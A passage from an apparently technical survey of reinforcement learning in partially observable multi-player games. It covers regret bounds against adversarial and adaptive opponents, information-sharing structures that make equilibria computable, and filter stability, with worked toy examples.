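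If the burglar avoids every camera, the guard has to guess which wing to search, so the maximin value is 1/2. The guard's fixed policy is to search the wing where a camera showed the burglar, or the north wing if no camera did. Against this guard, the burglar gets away only by starting in the south and avoiding every camera. With 20 floors there are about 1.05 million routes through the south wing, and only one of them has no cameras. After a failed attempt, the burglar learns only that the route had at least one camera. The burglar learns nothing from the half of the episodes that start in the north, so trying the routes one by one takes about a million episodes on average. Until the burglar finds the route without cameras, it earns nothing, which is an average of 1/2 per episode less than the maximin value.

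The burglar always knows the state, which is the burglar's own position, so $\alpha=1$. The burglar does not know what the guard has seen. In self-play, the algorithm could read the guard's record and learn from a single episode in the south wing which corridor to take on every floor.

The lower bound depends on the opponent's limited view of the state. Tian, Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that if both players see the state, a learner can approach the maximin value without observing the opponent's actions.

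### Learning from replays

Players of Dota, StarCraft and poker can often watch a replay of a finished game from the other players' point of view. Liu and colleagues therefore also study a setting in which all players reveal their observations and actions after each episode. Their algorithm for this setting, OMLE-Adversary, keeps a set $\mathcal B^k$ of models that fit the data, as OMLE-Equilibrium does. Before episode $k$ it looks for the model and the policy with the highest guaranteed value,

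$$(\theta^k,\pi_1^k)=\arg\max_{\theta\in\mathcal B^k,\;\pi_1}\;\min_{\pi_{-1}}V_1(\pi_1,\pi_{-1};\theta),$$

and plays $\pi_1^k$. The opponents play whatever they like. The algorithm then uses the full trajectory to update the set.

The learner never finds out the opponents' policies, but it doesn't need them to compare models. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of two parts:

$$\mathbb P^{\pi}_{\theta}(\tau)=\mathbb P_\theta(\mathbf o_{1:H}\mid\mathbf a_{1:H})\cdot\prod_{i}\prod_{h}\pi_i(a_{i,h}\mid\text{player } i\text{'s history}).$$

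The first part is the probability that the environment produces these observations if the players take these actions. The second is the probability that the players choose these actions given what they have seen. Only the first part depends on the model, so the second cancels when the learner subtracts one model's log-likelihood from another's.

For example, suppose both players in the sensor game read "left" and the opponent then goes left, which the opponent does with probability $q$ after this reading. This record has probability $0.34\,q$ if the sensors are right 80% of the time and $0.29\,q$ if they are right 70% of the time. The ratio is about 1.17 whatever $q$ is.

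If the learner sees the opponent's action but not the opponent's reading, the opponent's policy does not cancel. The learner has to sum the probabilities of all the readings the opponent might have had, and the policy appears in every term. For example, if the opponent's action agrees with the learner's own reading 58% of the time, the sensors could be right 70% of the time with an opponent who always follows them, or right 80% of the time with an opponent who follows them in 4/9 of the episodes and otherwise tosses a coin.

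Liu and colleagues prove that OMLE-Adversary's regret against the maximin value grows no faster than $\sqrt k$, with the same factors as their bound for self-play. As long as the true model $\theta^*$ is in $\mathcal B^k$, and with $\pi_{-1}^k$ for the opponents' actual policies,

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_{-1}}V_1(\pi_1,\pi_{-1};\theta^*)\;\le\;\min_{\pi_{-1}}V_1(\pi_1^k,\pi_{-1};\theta^k)\;\le\;V_1(\pi_1^k,\pi_{-1}^k;\theta^k).$$

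The first step holds because the algorithm chose the most favourable model, and the second because the actual opponents can't be worse for the learner than the worst possible ones. The learner's shortfall is therefore at most the amount by which $\theta^k$ overestimates the value of the policies the players used. The data come from these policies, so the earlier bound on prediction errors applies.

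The guarantee doesn't require the learner to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors the maximin value is 0, so a learner who chooses at random has no regret by this standard even if the opponent always plays rock.

Replays are also not enough when the game satisfies only the multi-step version of the weakly revealing condition. Liu and colleagues show this with a hidden combination lock in which the opponent has a button that reveals whether the state is good or bad. The button makes the game two-step weakly revealing with $\alpha=1$. In self-play, the algorithm would sometimes press it while exploring at random. But if the opponent never presses it, the learner faces an ordinary hidden lock, and the regret is again at least of order $\min\{2^L,k\}$, even though the learner sees everything the opponent sees and does.

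### Sampling models against an opponent

Qiu and colleagues adapt their sampling method to outside opponents by leaving out the exploiter. In each episode the algorithm draws one model, again favouring models with a high equilibrium value, and plays its own part of that model's equilibrium. The opponent does as it pleases, and the record of the episode updates the weights. The bound on the expected regret against the equilibrium value over $T$ episodes is

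$$4\sqrt{d_{\text{GEC}}\,H\,T\,\omega_p},$$

where $\omega_p$ is the same term for the prior as in the self-play bound. The adversarial version of the coefficient $d_{\text{GEC}}$ must satisfy its inequality for every sequence of policies the opponent might play, whereas in self-play the algorithm chooses both players' policies. For weakly revealing and decodable games, the bounds on the coefficient are nevertheless the same as in self-play.

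For the small game with 1,000 candidate models from the previous section, this gives about $112{,}000\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall is sure to be below 0.1 per episode only after about 1.3 trillion episodes. The figure for self-play is larger, about $476{,}000\sqrt T$, because it also has to cover the second player's regret and each player's worst case.

The algorithm can't explore by adding uniformly random actions, as some single-player methods do. In a game with two actions per player, this would require each of the four joint actions to have probability 1/4. The learner can randomise its own action, but if the opponent always picks the same one, two of the joint actions never occur. Qiu and colleagues prove that ordinary play is enough for weakly revealing and decodable games. A model may stay wrong about actions the opponent never takes, but these errors don't affect the rewards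 the learner receives.

The burglary example doesn't contradict this result, because the players in Qiu and colleagues' model share one history. In that model, the guard would always know where the burglar was, and the burglar would know this.

### Opponents who react to the learner's policy

The two methods above treat the opponent as someone who might do anything, so they have no way to aim for the cooperation that the copying opponent would have offered. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* sets this higher goal and pays for it with assumptions about how the opponent reacts. In episode $t$ the learner plays $\pi^t$ and the opponent responds with a policy $g^t$. If the learner kept playing $\pi$, the opponent would settle on a response $R_\infty(\pi)$. The policy regret over $T$ episodes is

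$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi}\big(R_\infty(\pi)\big)-V^{\pi^t}(g^t)\Big].$$

Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed in 2012 that low policy regret is impossible against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, an opponent might secretly pick one of two policies and cooperate forever if the learner starts with that policy, but never if it starts with the other. The learner then has an even chance of losing the opponent's cooperation for good in the first episode. The 2026 theorem therefore assumes that the opponent's response follows a fixed rule and depends only on the learner's last $m$ policies, including the current one. The copying opponent, for instance, has $m=2$. If the learner keeps playing the same policy, the response stops changing after $m-1$ episodes.

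The opponent must also respond smoothly. At any point in an episode, the opponent has seen some observations and taken some actions. Averaging the learner's policy over all the learner's histories that are consistent with this record gives $S(\pi)$, the action probabilities that the opponent should expect from the learner. To keep this definition from depending on the response it is meant to restrict, the average assumes that the opponent has played a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. If the learner changes from one constant policy $\pi$ to another, $\pi'$, the opponent's action probabilities $g$ may change by at most

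$$\lVert g(\pi)-g(\pi')\rVert_1\le L\,\lVert S(\pi)-S(\pi')\rVert_1 .$$

Here $L$ is a constant, no longer the size of a game. The copying opponent satisfies this condition with $L=1$. An opponent who cooperates only with learners who never defect does not satisfy it for any $L$, because even a tiny probability of defection changes the response completely. Some condition of this kind is necessary. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, a manuscript by Sang and Nguyen-Tang (2025), gives a counterexample without one, in which observations are informative and the opponent has bounded memory and a fixed rule.

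### Separating the world from the opponent

When the learner changes its policy, the opponent changes too, and the same actions may lead to different observations. Old data would be hard to use if the learner had to treat each policy as a new environment. The paper avoids this by splitting every step of the game into two operations:

$$J=G\circ W .$$

The world part $W$ depends only on the transition and emission probabilities, and describes what would happen next for each action the opponent might take. The opponent part $G$ weights these outcomes by the probability that the opponent takes each action, given the opponent's private history and the learner's policy.

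Suppose a door is locked in the next step with probability 0.9 if the opponent tries to block it and 0.2 otherwise. If the opponent tries half the time, the overall probability is 0.55. If the learner switches to a friendlier policy and the opponent then tries only 10% of the time, it falls to 0.27. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 belong to the world part and stay the same, so what the learner has found out about them remains valid.

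The learner usually can't see the opponent's history, so the exact version of this split has to track every history the opponent could have, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon. The bounds for finite games assume that both players' policies depend only on a window of recent observations.

### One policy per epoch

An algorithm that changed its policy in every episode would never see the opponent's settled response. The paper's algorithm therefore divides play into epochs and uses one policy in each. Epoch $e$ runs as follows:

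1. Find all combinations of a world model and an opponent model that fit the data almost as well as the best one.
2. Among these, choose the combination and the policy with the highest predicted value.
3. Play this policy for $m-1$ episodes so that the opponent's response settles, and discard the data.
4. Continue with the same policy for up to $2^e$ episodes and keep the data. After each episode, compare the log-likelihood of the chosen model with that of the best-fitting one, and end the epoch at once if the gap exceeds a threshold.

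If every epoch runs to its full length, 20 epochs cover about 2.1 million episodes. With $m=5$, the learner discards only 80 others.

The early-stopping test in step 4 is essential. Suppose the learner chooses among 21 slot machines. One pays out with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/2, but the learner considers any probability up to 7/8 possible. An untried machine then always looks better than one the learner has tested. Without the test, an algorithm that breaks ties in favour of untried machines commits to a new one in each epoch, for twice as long as the last. The paper shows that over a million episodes it may never reach the good machine, and then it loses 250,000 expected payouts compared with always playing that machine. With the test, the learner can detect a machine that pays out half the time instead of the expected 7/8 after about 100 episodes, because the gap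 in log-likelihood grows by about 0.41 per episode and passes a threshold of 40.

Early endings cause delay, because the opponent needs another $m-1$ episodes to settle after every new policy. The algorithm keeps early endings rare by requiring stronger evidence when $m$ is larger.

### Upper and lower bounds on policy regret

With high probability, the policy regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{H\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T,$$

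up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on how informative the observations are. Here $\beta_T$ is the margin for models that fit the data, and $d_E$ is the sum of two eluder dimensions, one for the world part and one for the opponent part.

In the proof, optimism again ensures that the shortfall in an episode is at most the amount by which the chosen model overestimates the policy's value. Let epoch $e$ last $n_e$ episodes and let $\Delta_e$ be the model's prediction error in that epoch. The early-stopping test limits $n_e\Delta_e^2$ for each epoch, because a large error soon shows up in the data. The eluder dimension limits how often a model that fits all the old data can be badly wrong about a new policy. Together they keep $\sum_e n_e\Delta_e^2$ below about $H\beta_T d_E$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

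$$\sum_e n_e\Delta_e\le\sqrt{T\sum_e n_e\Delta_e^2},$$

which gives the growth with $\sqrt T$.

The algorithm doesn't require the number of episodes $T$ in advance. A variant handles opponents whose memory never ends but fades by a factor $\gamma$ per episode. It waits about $\log(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes for the opponent's response to settle, or about 145 episodes when $\gamma=0.9$ and $T$ is one million.

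No algorithm can improve on the factor $\sqrt{d_ET}$. The paper proves this with a game in which the state is visible and the opponent always does the same thing. The learner's first action leads to one of $d$ states, each with its own coin, and heads gives a reward of 1. All the coins are fair except one, which is more likely to come up heads by a margin of order $\sqrt{d/T}$. With 100 coins and a million episodes, this margin is about 0.01. Telling such a coin from a fair one takes on the order of 10,000 tosses, so testing all 100 would take about a million episodes, which is all the learner has. A learner who hasn't found the coin loses about 0.01 per episode, or 10,000 in total, which is $\sqrt{dT}$. Since $d_E$ is proportional to $d$ in this game, the loss is of order $\sqrt{d_ET}$.

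The two bounds match only in $d_E$ and $T$, so the paper leaves open how regret must depend on the horizon and the opponent's memory. The computation is also hard, because the algorithm has to solve an optimistic planning problem in each epoch and refit its models after every episode. It is also an open question whether posterior sampling could achieve low policy regret.

### Why the burglary is no counterexample

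Low policy regret implies low regret against the maximin value, so the 2026 upper bound would contradict the 2022 lower bound if it applied to the burglary game. The upper bound's assumptions about the opponent don't exclude that game, because the guard always plays the same policy, which gives $m=1$ and $L=0$. The burglar even knows the policy.

The assumptions about observations do exclude it. Liu and colleagues require only that the joint observation be informative. The 2026 theorem more strictly requires that any difference between two candidate world parts show up in the learner's own next $\kappa$ observations. The world part includes what the opponent sees. If two candidate buildings differ only in which third-floor corridor has the camera, the burglar's view of the next few floors is the same in both.

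Making $\kappa$ as long as the whole game wouldn't help. Suppose a route passes cameras on floors 3 and 7 in one building, but only on floor 3 in the other. If the guard catches the burglar in both, the burglar's complete record is the same. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every error in the world part along the learner's path changes the distribution of the learner's record by at least a minimum amount. The bound on $d_E$ for finite games also grows exponentially with $\kappa$. With two observations per player, each extra step in the window multiplies the bound by about four.

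The condition is demanding because it must hold for every way the opponent might respond. If one possible opponent ignores its observations, the learner's record contains no information about those observations, so the condition requires the candidate worlds to agree on what the opponent sees. Likewise, if some possible opponent never takes a certain action, the candidates must agree on what that action does, which rules out the lock with the unused button. The learner must therefore either know these things beforehand or be sure that the opponent's behaviour will reveal them. Replays would show what the opponent saw, but the 2026 algorithm learns only from the learner's own record.

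## How does sharing information make equilibria computable?

The burglar couldn't learn because the guard's observations stayed private. Replays would reveal them after each episode, which helps a learner but is too late to help the players during the episode. If players also tell each other some of what they see and do as they play, they build a shared record from which they can all calculate the same belief. An equilibrium can then be much easier to compute.

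Sharing during play also changes the game, because players can act on the information they receive. The equilibria in this section are those of the game with sharing, and they may be quite different from those of the game without it.

### Coordinators and prescriptions

Nayyar and colleagues split what each player knows at step $h$ into common information $c_h$, which every player has, and private information $p_{i,h}$. They then imagine that each player has a coordinator who sees only the common information. The coordinator chooses a prescription, a rule that gives an action for each possible value of the player's private information, and the player applies this rule to their actual private information.

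This doesn't change the game's equilibria. A policy is a function of common and private information, so fixing the common information leaves a prescription. Each player's policy therefore matches one policy for that player's coordinator, and the two lead to the same play. A deviation that benefits a player in one version also benefits the corresponding player in the other.

The advantage is that all coordinators know the same things. They can describe the situation by a common belief, which covers both the hidden state and everybody's private information:

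$$\Pi_h(s,p_1,\dots,p_n)=\Pr\big(s_h=s,\;p_{1,h}=p_1,\dots,p_{n,h}=p_n\mid c_h\big).$$

If this belief doesn't depend on the players' past policies, it can play the part of a visible state, and backward induction works again:

1. At the last step, write down a one-step game for each possible common belief. Chance draws the state and the private information from the belief, each player sees their own part and acts, and the players receive their rewards.
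2. Find equilibrium prescriptions for each of these games and record their values.
3. Go back one step and do the same, but add the recorded value of the next common belief to each player's reward.
4. Repeat until the first step.

During play, each player can calculate the common belief, look up the prescription and follow it, so no actual coordinator is needed. The one-step games are finite, so they always have equilibria if players can randomise, and the procedure always finds an equilibrium of the whole game. It finds only equilibria in which the shared record affects play only through the common belief. In a two-player zero-sum game, this restriction does not affect the value found, since all equilibria have the same value, but in other games the procedure can miss equilibria in which players punish each other for earlier moves.

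### One step of the sensor game

Suppose the state in the sensor game stays the same for two steps. At each step both players get a new reading and choose left or right. They earn the rescuers' payoffs (10 if both choose correctly, −10 if both choose wrongly and −2 if they choose differently) but don't see them during play. After the first step, each player tells the other their reading and action.

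At the second step, the common information includes both first readings, and each player's new reading is private. A coordinator has four deterministic prescriptions: always left, always right, follow the new reading, or do the opposite. The table gives the value of three pairs of prescriptions.

| First readings | Common belief in left | Both always left | Both follow new reading | One always left, one follows |
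|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.94 | 8.82 | 5.36 | 6.94 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0 | 5.36 | 2 |

If both first readings are "left", both players should go left whatever their new readings are. If one player followed their new reading instead, the value would fall from 8.82 to 6.94. If the first readings disagree, both players should follow their new readings. The first readings agree with probability 0.68, so the second step is worth $0.68\cdot 8.82+0.32\cdot 5.36\approx 7.72$ on average. Without sharing, each player would know only their own two readings, and the best pair of policies would earn 5.46.

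At the first step the players have no common information, and their actions don't affect the state or the later readings. The coordinators therefore add 7.72 to every entry of the first table, and following the reading is again an equilibrium. The calculation needs four tables of 16 cells, one for the first step and one for each of the three possible beliefs at the second. A complete plan for the game has to specify an action for 2 situations at the first step and 8 at the second, even if it ignores past actions. Each player has 1,024 such plans, so a single table for the whole game would have about a million cells.

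When actions do affect the state, the players must also consider future costs. Nayyar and colleagues give a two-step example in which player 1 sees the state, player 2 reads it correctly two-thirds of the time, and the next state depends on whether their actions match. In one of the two states, player 1's two actions have the same expected first-step cost. Player 1 chooses the one more likely to match player 2's action, because a match makes a costly state less likely at the second step.

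In this example, the number of possible shared records grows by a factor of 16 at every step, but after the first step only three common beliefs are possible, because the last shared state and actions determine the belief. A ten-step version would need 28 one-step games.

### Beliefs that don't depend on past policies

This method doesn't work for the small poker game from earlier, because the belief after a bet depends on how often player 1 bluffs. Suppose everyone expects player 1 to bluff with probability 1/3, so that after a bet the common belief in a high card is 3/4. If player 1 secretly stops bluffing, the true probability after a bet is 1, but player 2 keeps using 3/4. Player 1 knows both the true probability and player 2's mistaken belief, and in a longer game player 1's best next move could depend on both, so the common belief no longer contains everything a player needs for a best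 reply.

The coordinators also can no longer choose actions separately for each piece of private information. How player 1 plays a low card changes what a bet reveals about their card, and therefore the value of betting with a high card.

With a one-step delay, the common belief about the state doesn't depend on the players' policies. All earlier observations and actions are public, so players can compute the belief from the transition and emission probabilities alone. The latest observations depend only on the state. With a two-step delay, a player's previous action is still private. If that action affects the state, the others must know the player's policy to calculate how likely each state is. Nayyar and colleagues note that the common belief can depend on policies for any delay longer than one step. If no action affects the state and players share only observations, the belief is independent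 of policies for any delay.

### Observations that are informative enough

A belief that doesn't depend on policies makes backward induction possible, but the number of common beliefs may still grow exponentially. The second condition is $\gamma$-observability, the requirement that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. In symbols, at every step and for all beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

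$$\lVert \mathbb O b-\mathbb O b'\rVert_1\ge\gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\mathbb O$ is the emission matrix for the joint observation.

In a game with two states, comparing the two columns of the matrix gives $\gamma$. The beliefs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ differ by 2 in total, so $\gamma$ is the total difference between the columns divided by 2. For a single sensor, the columns are $(0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$, which differ by 1.2, so $\gamma=0.6$. Using both players' sensors also gives $\gamma=0.6$. In the parity game, the columns for the joint observation differ by $4\cdot 0.5=2$, so $\gamma=1$, the highest possible value. One player's bit alone gives $\gamma=0$.

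Liu and Zhang illustrate $\gamma$ with a device that shows the true state with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise picks a state at random. The sensor behaves like this device with $\gamma = 0.6$, since showing the true state 60% of the time and guessing the other 40% makes it right 80% of the time. A device that goes blank instead of guessing has the same $\gamma$.

### Why one condition isn't enough

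Liu and Zhang first presented their results at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023 and have since extended them. They prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard with information sharing alone or observability alone. This holds for Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, in zero-sum and cooperative games.

Both proofs start from a hard single-player problem and add a dummy player who has only one action.

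- **Sharing without observability.** The dummy player always sees the same thing, and the players share everything. This tells the real player nothing new, so finding an equilibrium means solving the original problem.
- **Observability without sharing.** The dummy player sees the hidden state but never tells anyone. The joint observation now determines the state, so $\gamma=1$, but the real player knows no more than before.

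In the second construction, an algorithm that pools the players' records could easily learn the rules, but it is hard to compute a good policy for a player who doesn't see the pooled records during play.

### Planning with a recent window

When the rules are known, Liu and Zhang first consider backward induction over the complete shared record. Its computing time is proportional to the number of possible records times a polynomial in the number of possible combinations of the players' private information and the game's other sizes. If players forget nothing, the number of records times the number of combinations is at least $(OA)^{h-1}$ at step $h$, where $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. For the sensor game with two actions per player, this lower bound is about 69 billion at step 10, however the players divide their information into common and private.

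The remedy is to throw away old common information. For one-step delayed sharing, planning then works as follows:

1. Choose a window length $L$ and keep only the last $L$ steps of the shared record. Call this window $\hat c$.
2. For each possible window, pretend that all states were equally likely when the window began, and apply Bayes' rule to everything in it. This gives an approximate common belief $\hat\Pi$.
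3. Average the rewards over this belief, as described below.
4. Use the same belief to calculate the probabilities of the next piece of common information, which determines the next window.
5. Run backward induction with windows in place of beliefs.

Liu and Zhang let rewards depend on the hidden state and the joint action. Under the prescriptions $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$ (these have subscripts, unlike the observability constant), player $i$'s expected reward is

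$$\hat r_i(\hat c,\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n)=\sum_{s,\mathbf p,\mathbf a}\hat\Pi(s,\mathbf p\mid\hat c)\,\prod_j\gamma_j(a_j\mid p_j)\;r_i(s,\mathbf a).$$

For example, if the window shows two "left" readings and both players always go left, the sum is $\tfrac{16}{17}\cdot 10-\tfrac{1}{17}\cdot 10\approx 8.82$, as in the table above. The formula requires the names of the states, which are part of the known rules.

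The window has to be long enough that the invented starting point hardly matters. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proved that, in an observable game with a single player, new observations steadily reduce the error from a wrong starting belief, whatever the transition probabilities are. Liu and Zhang extend this result to the common belief and show that a window of order $\gamma^{-4}\log(S/\epsilon)$, where $S$ is the number of states, is long enough to keep the average error below $\epsilon$. The error may still be large after some very unlikely records. Requiring a small error after every record could make the number of windows exponential again, even for one player.

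These errors add up over the game. Suppose the approximate model's rewards are wrong by at most $\epsilon_r$ on average, its probabilities for the next common information by $\epsilon_z$, and each one-step equilibrium is accurate to within $\epsilon_e$. No player can then gain more than

$$2H\epsilon_r+H^2\epsilon_z+H\epsilon_e$$

by deviating in the true game. With ten steps, $\epsilon_r=\epsilon_z=0.0005$ and $\epsilon_e=0.001$, this is 0.07 out of a possible total of 10.

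In each one-step game, a player with ten possible private readings and three actions has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ deterministic prescriptions. But a randomised prescription consists of only 30 probabilities, three for each reading, and the player's expected reward is linear in them when the other players' prescriptions are fixed. Standard learning methods for games can therefore find an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of probabilities. They find Nash equilibria if the game is zero-sum or cooperative, and correlated or coarse correlated equilibria otherwise.

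Altogether, for one-step delayed sharing, planning takes time

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log(SH/\epsilon)},$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial for a fixed $\gamma$. To see where such growth lies, take a problem of size $n=1{,}000$. The quasi-polynomial $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while the exponential $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

### Learning the shortened game

A learner who doesn't know the rules can't calculate the approximate belief in step 2. Liu and Zhang estimate the shortened game directly from episodes in which the algorithm controls all the players and records everything they see:

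1. Find policies that reach every state that can be reached reasonably often. For this they use a single-player exploration method from *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, treating the players as one.
2. Follow these policies for the early part of an episode, then act at random for the length of a window. Do this for every step of the game.
3. For each window, count how often each combination of private information occurs. For each window, combination and joint action, count the next joint observations and average the rewards.
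4. Solve the estimated game by backward induction.
5. The exploration method returns several candidate sets of policies, so repeat steps 2 to 4 for each. Then test the resulting equilibria in the real game against the best deviations that the estimated models suggest, and keep the one from which players gain least by deviating.

Step 3 avoids having to try every prescription. With ten readings and three actions each, two players have about 3.5 billion pairs of deterministic prescriptions. The probability of private information $\mathbf p$, actions $\mathbf a$ and next observation $\mathbf o'$ splits into three factors:

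$$\Pr(\mathbf p\mid\hat c)\cdot\prod_j\gamma_j(a_j\mid p_j)\cdot\Pr(\mathbf o'\mid\hat c,\mathbf p,\mathbf a).$$

The coordinators choose the middle factor, so the learner only has to estimate the other two. For each window, this involves 100 combinations of readings and 900 combinations of readings and actions.

The learner also doesn't need to identify the hidden states, because it averages the rewards it has recorded. It must observe rewards during learning, but the final policies use only common and private information.

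With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm finds an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, and both its computing time and its number of episodes are at most

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\epsilon}}\log\frac1\delta .$$

OMLE-Equilibrium needs only polynomially many episodes, but its computation has no such bound. The new method needs more episodes but avoids searching over all models and all plans.

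In small early tests, Liu and Zhang compared their method with two others that also compress common information. On a task where two agents have to avoid a door with a tiger behind it, theirs scored 13.1 over three steps and 37.7 over seven, while the others scored below zero. On a box-pushing task the gap was much smaller, and one of the older methods was slightly better over three steps.

### Who shares what

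Liu and Zhang prove their results for five patterns of sharing, all taken from Nayyar and colleagues. They mention power control and network routing as applications. The other examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| What players share | What stays private | Where this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at once | Nothing | Robots with a fast, reliable link |
| Everything, one step late | Each player's latest observation | Power control in wireless networks |
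| Player 1's observations at once, player 2's one step late, and all past actions | Player 2's latest observation | A drone that streams video to a base station and gets a delayed reply |
| Player 1's observations and actions at once, player 2's observations $d$ steps late, where only player 1 affects the state | Player 2's last $d$ observations | Network routing, where data reach some hosts later than others |
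| All observations $d$ steps late, where nobody affects the state | Each player's last $d$ observations | Traders who follow the weather and exchange reports |

In the last two patterns, the delay adds a term proportional to $d$ to the exponent, so the delay must be short compared with the length of the game. Qiu and colleagues assume the first pattern for their sampling method.

Liu and Zhang suggest that the last pattern can model repeated games with incomplete information. It doesn't cover the usual form of Aumann and Maschler's game, because the players in that game see each other's moves. What a move reveals about the matrix depends on the maximiser's policy, so the common belief also depends on that policy.

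Players share information most naturally when they want similar things, as when cars from the same company warn each other about the road ahead. An opponent has little reason to reveal anything, so the rules of a competitive game must force players to share. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) applies the common-information approach to potential games, in which a single function measures what any player gains by deviating. In the paper's setting, each player puts part of their observations into a memory that everyone can read.

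### Why the best team policy is harder

If all players have the same reward, they usually want the best joint policy, not just an equilibrium. Nayyar and colleagues show that such a team does not need policy-independent beliefs. Its members agree on a joint policy beforehand and have no reason to deviate, so each can work out which prescriptions the others are using and update the common belief correctly.

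But the one-step problems become harder. An algorithm can reach an equilibrium by improving one player's prescription at a time until it can improve neither. This equilibrium may be a poor one. For example, when rescuers lose 20 for splitting up, the algorithm may stop with both following their sensors. To be sure of finding the best result, an algorithm may have to compare combinations of prescriptions, and the example with ten readings has 3.5 billion combinations.

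Liu and Zhang prove that this is NP-hard for two players, even with one-step delayed sharing and $\gamma=1$. The proof uses a game with a single step, which ends before anyone has shared anything. They also give three conditions under which the one-step problem becomes tractable:

- **One player at a time affects the state.** The reward must also be a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one player's action. The value then splits into a separate part for each player, and each can choose independently.
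- **The players' knowledge is nested.** The players can be put in an order in which each one knows everything that the previous ones know. An algorithm can then treat them as a single player who acts several times and learns more before each action.
- **The game splits into separate parts.** Each player has their own state, observations and rewards, and nobody affects anyone else's.

With observability, the first two conditions are enough for a quasi-polynomial algorithm under every pattern in the table except one-step delayed sharing, though the patterns with a delay of $d$ steps also require the reward to be a sum of separate terms. One-step delayed sharing requires the game to split into separate parts, which leaves little of the original team problem. The rescuers' game meets neither requirement because its payoff depends on whether the two players choose the same door.

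### What the guarantee costs

The exponent contains the factor $\gamma^{-4}$, so halving $\gamma$, which measures the quality of the observations, makes the exponent 16 times as large. The constant is also enormous, because each step in the proof multiplies a measure of the error in the belief by $1-\gamma^4/2^{40}$, which is barely less than 1. With two states, $\gamma=0.6$ and an error of 0.1, the proof guarantees that a window is long enough only once it reaches about 37 trillion steps. The theorem therefore describes how the amount of computation grows with the size of the game, but gives almost no indication of the window that a particular game needs.

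The more recent *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a much better exponent for a single player and replaces observability with a weaker condition. A problem is $\rho$-decodable if some rule guesses the state from the current observation correctly with probability at least $\rho$ in every state. The earlier, stricter meaning of "decodable" corresponds to $\rho=1$. The planning time has an exponent of order $\log(H/\epsilon)/\rho$, and $\rho$ is always at least a constant times $\gamma^2$.

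$\rho$ can be far larger than $\gamma$. A sensor that is right 51% of the time has $\gamma=0.02$ and $\rho=0.51$, so $\gamma^{-4}$ is 6.25 million while $1/\rho$ is about 2. The bell game has $\gamma=0$ because it has fewer observations than states. It still has $\rho=1/2$, because a player who hears the bell knows the room and a player who hears nothing can guess between the other two.

The proof works because a correct guess makes everything before it irrelevant. If guesses are right 80% of the time, the chance that three in a row are wrong is 0.8%. The player doesn't know which guess was right, so the algorithm tracks how likely each recent guess is to be the last correct one. The belief may still depend on the distant past, but this short summary approximates it well enough. The new condition is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the best $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas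 finding the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard.

Dobson and colleagues assume that the player knows the rules. Their condition isn't enough for learning, because the hidden lock satisfies it and finding the combination still takes exponentially many episodes. The lock has one good and one bad state, so a coin toss guesses the state correctly half the time, which gives $\rho=1/2$. If the exponential time hypothesis is true, which says that a standard logic problem takes exponential time, no planning algorithm for observable problems can in general run substantially faster than quasi-polynomial time, even with one player and a constant $\gamma$.

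The method needs much more computation as the number of players grows, because the base $AO$ counts joint actions and joint observations. If each player has three actions and two observations, two players have up to 60 million different windows of five steps, and ten players have up to $8\times10^{38}$. Private information can also be a problem, because Liu and Zhang shorten only the common record. Sang and Maheshwari shorten both the common record and private information in games that never end, by assuming that old information loses its influence. Liu and Zhang leave open how to avoid exponential growth with the number of players and how to do without a central algorithm. Jordan and Kamgarpour do without a central algorithm, but only for players whose states evolve independently.

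## Can players rely on recent history and learn without a coordinator?

The methods of Sang and Maheshwari and of Jordan and Kamgarpour both let players forget old information. Both methods rely on filter stability, the property that old information loses its influence on present beliefs.

### How old information fades

A filter is a procedure that updates a belief after every observation. It is stable if two observers who start with different beliefs, but see the same signals and apply Bayes' rule, move closer to agreement as signals arrive. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, describe two mechanisms that can make a filter stable. The state may mix, meaning it changes so randomly that its starting point soon hardly matters, or the signals may be informative enough for both observers to track the state whatever they believed at first.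 Observability, the condition Liu and Zhang use, relies on informative signals.

Suppose a sensor is right 80% of the time and the state switches between left and right with probability 0.24 at each step. One observer starts with a belief of 0.9 in "left" and the other with 0.1. After one step and a "left" reading, their beliefs are 0.91 and 0.62. After a second step and another "left" reading, they are 0.91 and 0.84, so the gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.07. It shrinks more slowly after some other readings, but each step multiplies it by at most 0.70.

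Jordan and Kamgarpour require a bound of this kind at every step. For any two histories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ of the same length, any joint action $a$ and any joint observation $o$, the beliefs $b$ must satisfy

$$\lVert b(\cdot\mid\tau,a,o)-b(\cdot\mid\tau',a,o)\rVert_{TV}\le(1-\rho)\,\lVert b(\cdot\mid\tau)-b(\cdot\mid\tau')\rVert_{TV},$$

where the norm is the total variation distance and $\rho$ is a positive constant. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.3.

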